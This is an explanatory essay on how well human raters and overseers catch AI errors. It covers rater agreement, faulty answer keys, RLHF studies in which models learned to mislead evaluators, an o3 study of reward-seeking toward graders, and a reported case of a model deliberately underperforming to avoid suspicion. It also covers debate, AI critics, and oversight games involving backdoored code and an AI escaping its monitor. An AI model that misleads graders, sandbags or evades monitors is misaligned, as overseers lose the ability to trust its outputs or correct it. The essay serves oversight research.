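Specialists often disagree. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark for AI, physicians judged whether AI responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Nearly every case had just two physicians, and they agreed about 77.5% of the time. Of all the verdicts, 77% were "met", so two people giving verdicts at random in that proportion would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was only about 13 percentage points higher than that.

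GDPval's graders scored 70.8% for agreement, by a more generous measure. A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was one minus the difference between these numbers, so a tie and a win counted as half an agreement. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56%. When other experts looked again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated the model's work as better about 23% of the time.

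Removing outlying raters would have barely improved these figures on HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. However, the 2.4% reflects how lenient each physician was, and two equally lenient physicians can differ greatly in how often they are right.

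Problems with the questions mattered more. When a question lacked necessary information or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when it involved no uncertainty. The odds were not higher for questions to which medicine has no clear answer. But missing information and ambiguity accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

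These figures show that one expert's verdict is an unreliable basis for a decision about one output. They don't measure how often the experts were right, since physicians who trained on the same guidelines may make the same mistakes.

An AI grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on the HealthBench verdicts using macro F1, a score that gives the "met" and "not met" labels equal weight. A grader that marked everything "met" would score below 0.5. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. A grader that always gives the most common opinion will match most physicians even when they are wrong, so the higher score doesn't necessarily make Gemma a better judge of medicine. Gemma also scored one AI system 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hardest questions than OpenAI had reported with a different grader.

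Agreement is least informative when serious failures are rare. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse microscope images, a cell biologist and an AI judge agreed on 97% of the critical items. But the biologist marked only 8 of the 221 items as failures, and the judge caught four of those. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with the biologist 96% of the time.

Agreement also depends on what people are grading. GDPval's graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, raters may well agree less with each other even if they are as skilled as before.

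### When the answer key is wrong

Developers could instead judge their raters against an answer key from experts, but such keys can contain many errors. Researchers found many in the key to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. To build it, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from specialists, kept only those that leading AI models failed, and put these through two stages of review.

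FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam, using an AI agent to search the literature and independent specialists to examine the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises the results: published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

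The exam's creators then did their own check and found a lower error rate of about 18%. A stricter count, closer to FutureHouse's, raised it to 25%, but even the lower rate is high enough to cause problems.

The rule of keeping only questions that the best models get wrong probably contributed. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models solve 80% of the sound questions but never give the wrong official answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the rule keeps all 50 faulty ones and only 190 of the 950 sound ones, so 21% of the remaining questions are faulty. If the models solved 95% of the sound questions, the share would be 51%. The share of faulty questions in such a test will therefore rise as models improve, unless someone checks every question carefully.

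In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used specialists and AI models to recheck all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as written, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. The repairs fixed problems ranging from wrong answers to faulty notation, so more than 668 of the original answers may have been right. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. This suggests the repairs helped, but using AI models to help with the checking could have favoured the answers that models tend to give.

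Errors like these are particularly unfair to good raters. If 29% of the answers in a yes-or-no key were wrong, a rater who was always right would agree with the key only 71% of the time, below the 75% that OpenAI wanted from its InstructGPT raters.

### Why training makes blind spots worse

Raters' random mistakes do limited damage in RLHF. If raters choose the worse of two answers 20% of the time at random, the better answer still wins four comparisons out of five, and the reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, can learn to score it higher given enough examples. But if raters always overlook the same kind of error, more ratings only reinforce the reward model's tendency to treat that error as acceptable.

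Training increases the number of errors that raters miss. Suppose a model faces questions it can't answer. Half of its answers are obviously wrong, and raters approve 10% of those. The other half are wrong but polished, and raters approve 70%. Raters therefore catch 60% of the wrong answers overall. Since polished answers earn more reward, the model learns to write only those. Raters then catch 30%, although they are as skilled as before.

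Raters' verdicts shape the next version of the model, so when raters miss bad outputs, training can teach the model to produce more of them. The share of bad outputs that raters caught before a round of training may therefore be far too high an estimate of what they catch afterwards. This differs from a hospital board reviewing a CT tool's scan reports, where missing some bad reports doesn't teach the tool to produce more.

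One of OpenAI's first models trained on human preferences was meant to summarize text, but it learned mostly to copy sentences from the original, which its raters liked. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, later researchers blamed poor feedback. Raters can easily check a copied sentence, but it is much harder for them to notice that a summary has left out the main point.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

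In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with people, using two small language models. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers had an answer key for both tasks, so they knew which outputs were wrong.

The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers, and ten students who knew Python to judge code. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they caught the errors on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

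| Task | What training rewarded | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, though the models were barely more accurate. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. But those programs were harder to read, and often passed all the evaluators' tests even when they were wrong. The reading-comprehension model had become better at making up evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

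Wen and colleagues point out that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, and that the evaluators judged only whether outputs were right or wrong. Specialists given a day might have caught many more of the errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, arguing that major bugs in the training made the set-up unrealistic. The reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it could not distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one, and the model in training could earn more reward by sounding convincing. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in roughly 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

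Chandna and colleagues repeated the second reading experiment with full passages, a newer model and changed prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts to the text were less severe. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage deliberately, because real raters don't have time to read long documents, and that many developers also shorten texts.

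The disagreement is therefore partly about how little a realistic rater knows. A rater who can't check an answer at all is in much the same position as the reward model without the passage, but a rater with a few minutes can check some of it. The original experiment is good evidence that people can become worse at catching a model's errors after the model is trained against a poor grader. It is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and the models it used are now very old.

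### Models that aim at the grader

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model could learn to mislead people without being aware that anyone was grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. This is hard to see in normal use because seeking a good grade and following the developer's intent lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

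The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task but OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

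| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

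The graders in that training were automated, and the study does not show that models can work out what human raters will miss. If models learn to do so, raters' blind spots will matter more, because a model that reasons about its grader could search for them, while one that only repeats whatever earned approval has to find them by chance. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

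### An order of checks for a rating team

Someone who runs a rating team could work in this order, because a fault in an early step spoils the later ones:

1. Sort the work by the knowledge it needs, and let raters skip what they can't judge. If many people skip the same kind of question, hire specialists for it.
2. Check the answer key. Have two specialists answer each question separately and give their sources, then repair or remove those on which they disagree.
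3. Test candidates in each subject they will rate, on both faulty and sound outputs. Record their catch rates and false-alarm rates, and treat agreement with the researchers as a separate result.
4. Read the instructions as a rater would, and make sure they say what to do with an answer that is helpful but false.
5. Hide test questions in normal work, with errors from the current model where possible. Wait for enough results before removing anyone. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 75%, a rater who is right 80% of the time fails about one test in five, and one who is right only 65% of the time passes about one in four.
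6. Have two people rate a random sample of outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. When they disagree, look for missing information or ambiguous wording before blaming either of them.
7. Give specialists plenty of time to recheck random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs. Accepted outputs alone show how many errors got through, but not what share the raters caught.
8. Repeat the recheck after every round of training, on outputs from the new model. If raters approve more outputs but the specialists find no more of them correct, stop training on those ratings until the raters have more time, better information or more expertise.

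## Whether AI assistance makes overseers more competent

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant to help them catch more errors. Similarly, the hospital board could ask a chatbot to explain each scan report before deciding whether to accept it. But if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the system being checked, or is the same system, overseers may become more confident and less likely to catch an error.

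### Sandwiching

To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers need overseers who can't already do the task, and an answer key. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get both, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it without help from experts, and then experts who know more than the model mark the answers. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system better than any expert, except that here the experts can check afterwards whether the non-experts succeeded.

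Cotra's example was medical advice. People with no medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They would keep trying until they were satisfied, and then doctors would assess the result. If it was poor, the researchers would try another method. The aim is to find a method that works so reliably at the first attempt that doctors don't need to check the result.

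Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

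| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but these results are averages for only four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusions were reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

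Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely do. This doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. Their overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, weighted by confidence, the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on 81% of those.

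### Answering what they knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations to find out how the model had helped. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

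The pattern in the messages is weak evidence for this, because people would also send more messages about harder questions. But the strategy could account for the result. Suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the MMLU questions and guessed the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time. They would score 57% on their own, as they did. The model's overall accuracy without extra prompting was also 57%. If it was equally accurate on the questions participants didn't know, and they copied its answers to those, they would score 76%. They actually scored 75% with the model's help. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so the participants may have done some useful checking as well.

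QuALITY showed no such pattern. Participants there could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, which let them check answers they wouldn't have had time to find themselves.

The difference between checking and deferring matters more as models improve. Someone who defers to the model on everything they don't know can correct it only when it gets something wrong that they do know. Once the model is right about everything they know, they catch none of its errors, so their accuracy is the same as the model's.

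Recchia and colleagues then tested assistance on questions that few participants could answer. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, about questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people it was helping were right only 69%. Others also saw short arguments for both answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

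### Sixteen hours of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4 and learned that its answers were right most of the time, but not always. Half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4, in the form of six questions whose answers might show whether it was right.
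3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the guidance answered 73% correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each person did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question, and on average they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Scores varied so little between people that the guidance is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than two percentage points.

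Research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose more when GPT-4 was right. But their confidence also rose when GPT-4 was wrong. One participant who found the law hard to follow wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Others became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the answer.

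When someone researches a model's answer and finds nothing that contradicts it, that is good evidence for the answer only if they would probably have found a contradiction had it been wrong. Suppose they start out 75% confident in the answer, and their research never casts doubt on a right answer. If it would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 94%. If it would expose a wrong answer only 20% of the time, their confidence should rise to 79%. People working outside their field may not know how likely their research is to expose a wrong answer.

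Recchia and colleagues attribute the result partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It can add to automation bias when a person accepts an answer because it came from a capable system, then reads everything they find as support for it.

The guidance was also poor. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A model that can't identify why its answer is wrong may not be able to direct people to the error.

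Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tested on two-choice questions. They say confirmation bias may be weaker when answers are easier to check, for instance when the overseers are experts. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%).

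Evidence of a fault doesn't always help either. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants saw evidence of the hidden fault but misinterpreted it.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight data sets, which covered subjects such as factual questions, unsafe actions by AI agents and deception by AI models. Three or more people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

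The most useful measure in the study is human accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. On yes-or-no questions, this is the same as the catch rate. With more than two options, it is stricter than the catch rate, because a person can reject the model's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

Some raters had no help, and others had one of two kinds:

- **Top three answers.** Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. They appeared in random order, and raters didn't see how confident the model was in each.
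- **Subtasks.** Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it gave consistently when asked several times. Raters could edit those, and had to answer the remaining questions themselves.

| | Top three answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right | rose by 7.3 points | rose by 11.5 points |
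| Human accuracy on all items | fell from 62.5% to 61.7% | rose from 62.5% to 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the two effects nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, so the 16.1-point fall in accuracy on those items lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. The 7.3-point rise on the other items raised it by 4.8 points. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that showing raters Sonnet's answers made little difference, even though the raters then corrected far fewer of its errors.

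This is especially worrying for safety checks. Raters recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans for AI agents without help, 81.2% with the top three answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, so the overall effect was much like that of a higher threshold for rejecting plans.

The help may have failed because raters rarely corrected Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of spotting AI deception, and 16% of the time in a test of predicting which reply a person had preferred. Choosing from the list at random would have done better. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so either Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer was more convincing or the raters found that answer attractive themselves.

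When tasks were split into subtasks, people often had little left to do. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result. On two of the data sets, the models used for comparison could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters may have seen different answers from the ones used to decide where the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained no ethics review, and they did not release the ratings for other researchers to reanalyse. But the falls were similar with two models and two kinds of help, which makes it less likely that one badly designed screen caused the result.

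### Choosing between the human and the model

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer might do better by having them answer separately and then choosing between their answers. In the data from Shi and colleagues, unassisted people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. Someone who always chose the right answer whenever either gave it would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

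Nobody knows how to choose between the human and the model that well. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data sets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. The gain that Xu and colleagues had found with GPT-5-mini was also small, at 0.4 points.

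The confidence measures were too weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one of Sonnet's answers was right and another was wrong, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time. For people, agreement among raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. Chance would give 50% in both cases.

The 78.0% also makes the opportunity look larger than it is. If every question had two answers and the humans chose by tossing a coin, they would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the humans or Sonnet had it would then score about 83%, even though the coin tosses contained no information. Some of the real raters' correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and no rule can reliably identify those.

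The same caution applies to the correlations between errors, which were 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A second model is therefore more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistakes, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But random errors also lower a correlation, so people's mistakes can differ from a model's even if their judgement isn't especially valuable.

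One possible improvement is to show people the model's evidence without its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking. When raters saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the claims the model got wrong than they did with no help. When they saw only its evidence or its search results, they did slightly better on those claims than with no help, though the improvement could have been chance. Showing two opposing verdicts, each with its own reasoning, also seemed to reduce over-reliance.

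### Debates before human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and a less capable judge picks one. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method works if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters argued about QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software had verified. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes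 and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters and human judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which the debaters had no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer in each experiment.

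| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | After a debate | After hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate won by about ten points in the first and third rows. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters were an exception, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. They often repeated quotations, and judges found them worse than people at answering the other side. GPT-4 was also worse than people at deceiving judges, who were wrong 13% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 40% of the time when a human adviser did.

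Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters make debate more or less reliable, using AI judges and selecting the most persuasive of several arguments. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. The debate result is encouraging, but it depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to know.

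Human judges' confidence was more informative after debates than in the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly. A developer could use a similar threshold to decide which cases need a closer look.

### Why the baseline matters

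In all these debate experiments, the researchers told the single adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore score 50%. Real AI systems usually give their best answer, and are often right much more than half the time. When the adviser chooses its own answer, the test is called "open consultancy", and it is much harder for debate to beat.

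In Khan and colleagues' data, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people who judged debates scored 88%. A person who copied the AI judge's answers would therefore have been more accurate than the people who judged debates. If debate gives 88% accuracy regardless of what the model would have answered by itself, it is better than copying the model only when the model would be wrong more than 12% of the time.

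The better baseline depends on what an overseer is worried about. If the model might deliberately mislead people about a few important questions, its good record on ordinary ones is weak evidence that it can be trusted on those, and an adviser who is wrong half the time is a reasonable baseline. If the worry is ordinary mistakes, overseers should have to be more accurate than the model's own answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

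Carro and colleagues' trial doesn't fill that gap, because its single adviser also defended an assigned answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. The human judges would have done far better by copying its answers than by listening to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

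Judges in the story experiments began with no reason to favour either answer, but real overseers often already have an opinion. Carro and colleagues therefore chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had taken a similar approach to claims about COVID-19.

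The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Among judges with a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started below 50% on a two-way question, so some of its members could have improved just by guessing again, and its final score was not far above 50%. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs without making people reliable judges of the subject.

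Groups of judges did better. When they voted after reading a debate, with confident judges' votes given more weight, they chose the right answer 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before reading it. Discussing the debate didn't improve their accuracy, so a developer could skip the discussion and rely on the vote alone.

Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches using one of four tricks: stressing a point early to influence how judges took the rest, adding length, adding jargon, or using faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards the side that used the trick by an average of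 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a clear effect when tested separately.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so an average attempt at manipulation would probably have less effect. But training that rewarded debaters for winning would select arguments in a similar way. Both sides could also learn the tricks, and their effects might partly cancel out. The experiment didn't test this because only one side used a trick in each debate.

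### Critics and planted bugs

A simpler kind of help is an AI critic, a model that points out faults in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. To have a record of the bugs a critic should find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors ran an AI critic on the code up to three times and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

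Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Even so, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote short reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries.

In a test on bugs that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's code, people who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews. They did raise fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, because they deleted some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported. A developer who wants to catch more bugs may therefore gain more from a better AI critic than from adding a person to check its comments.

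AI critics can also find faults that people have missed. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw its comments found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without a critic gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers previously rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% includes only answers that it had flagged. Its comments could also have persuaded some people to see a serious fault where there was none.

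McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, but didn't test this. They warn that a critic could add consistent biases of its own to the ratings, and that planted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally. Also, most of the code was short, whereas AI agents now change many files at once.

The contractors' rule about missed bugs would be useful in testing any assistant. If a hospital tested its board only on false scan reports that the chatbot caught, the board could score well by agreeing with it. The hospital should also include reports the chatbot gets wrong, have some members judge them without its help, and compare their catch rate with that of the members who had help.

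## Overseeing systems that no expert can check

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to count the wrong answers. Doctors can do this for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but not for a system that knows more medicine than any doctor. Planting errors doesn't solve this problem, because testers can plant only errors they understand. A panel of experts may not solve it either, because they may all miss the same error.

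Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. An operation may show that the CT tool was right about a bleed that no radiologist could see. But the hospital has to act on the report before then, and some work never gets such a clear test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warns of an "alien science", in which AI systems produce results that people find very hard to verify. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for known correct answers.

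### Projecting from smaller gaps

Testers can measure overseers against systems only somewhat more capable than they are, where an answer key still exists, and then extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with language models in both roles. They call the overseer the Guard and the model trying to get past it Houdini, and used four games:

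- **Mafia.** Villagers (Guards) try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** Houdini hides a fault in a program, which only a particular input triggers. The Guard says whether the program contains one.
- **Wargames.** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI escaped.

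Engels and colleagues used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Under Elo, a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once models play as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

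In two of the four oversight games, Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Both roles improved in Mafia, with Guards improving faster, while Houdinis improved faster in Backdoor Code.

Engels and colleagues then used the trends to study oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. The Guard then wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points more capable. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting it into three equal steps lowers the overall success rate to 56%, so two steps are best. Without the Guard's advantage,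 oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" projects that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is discouraging, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

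These figures depend on the trends continuing well beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The trend may not hold in Backdoor Code, where stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. That improvement has to stop once every backdoor works, so the projection may be too pessimistic. But it will be too optimistic if much stronger models also learn to hide backdoors better.

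The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, but a deceptive model that got through the first step would become the overseer in the second. As Engels and colleagues describe Backdoor Code, Guards judged only programs that contained a backdoor. A Guard that flagged every program would have won every game, so the ratings don't measure false alarms.

This method applies to work that someone can turn into a game with a known winner. A regulator could use it to test its own staff, measuring their catch rate across several generations of models on tasks that still have an answer key. A steady fall in that rate would be a useful early warning, but a flat trend would offer limited reassurance because the next model might use a trick that no earlier model had used.

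### Scoring the procedure

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts need honest answers to earn more than dishonest ones. This can be true even if the judge is often wrong. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore score the whole procedure by how much it favours the truth. Their agent score difference is

log P(right answer, after the AI argues for it) − log P(wrong answer, after the AI argues for it),

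where P is the probability the judge gives to that answer. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one. If the judge gives 80% to the right answer in one run and 60% to the wrong answer in the other, the score is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29.

An imaginary procedure called OpenTrust shows why the score isn't based on the judge's accuracy. In OpenTrust, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI is right 95% of the time, so is the judge. But the probability that the judge believes the AI is 1 whether the AI tells the truth or lies, so the score is zero.

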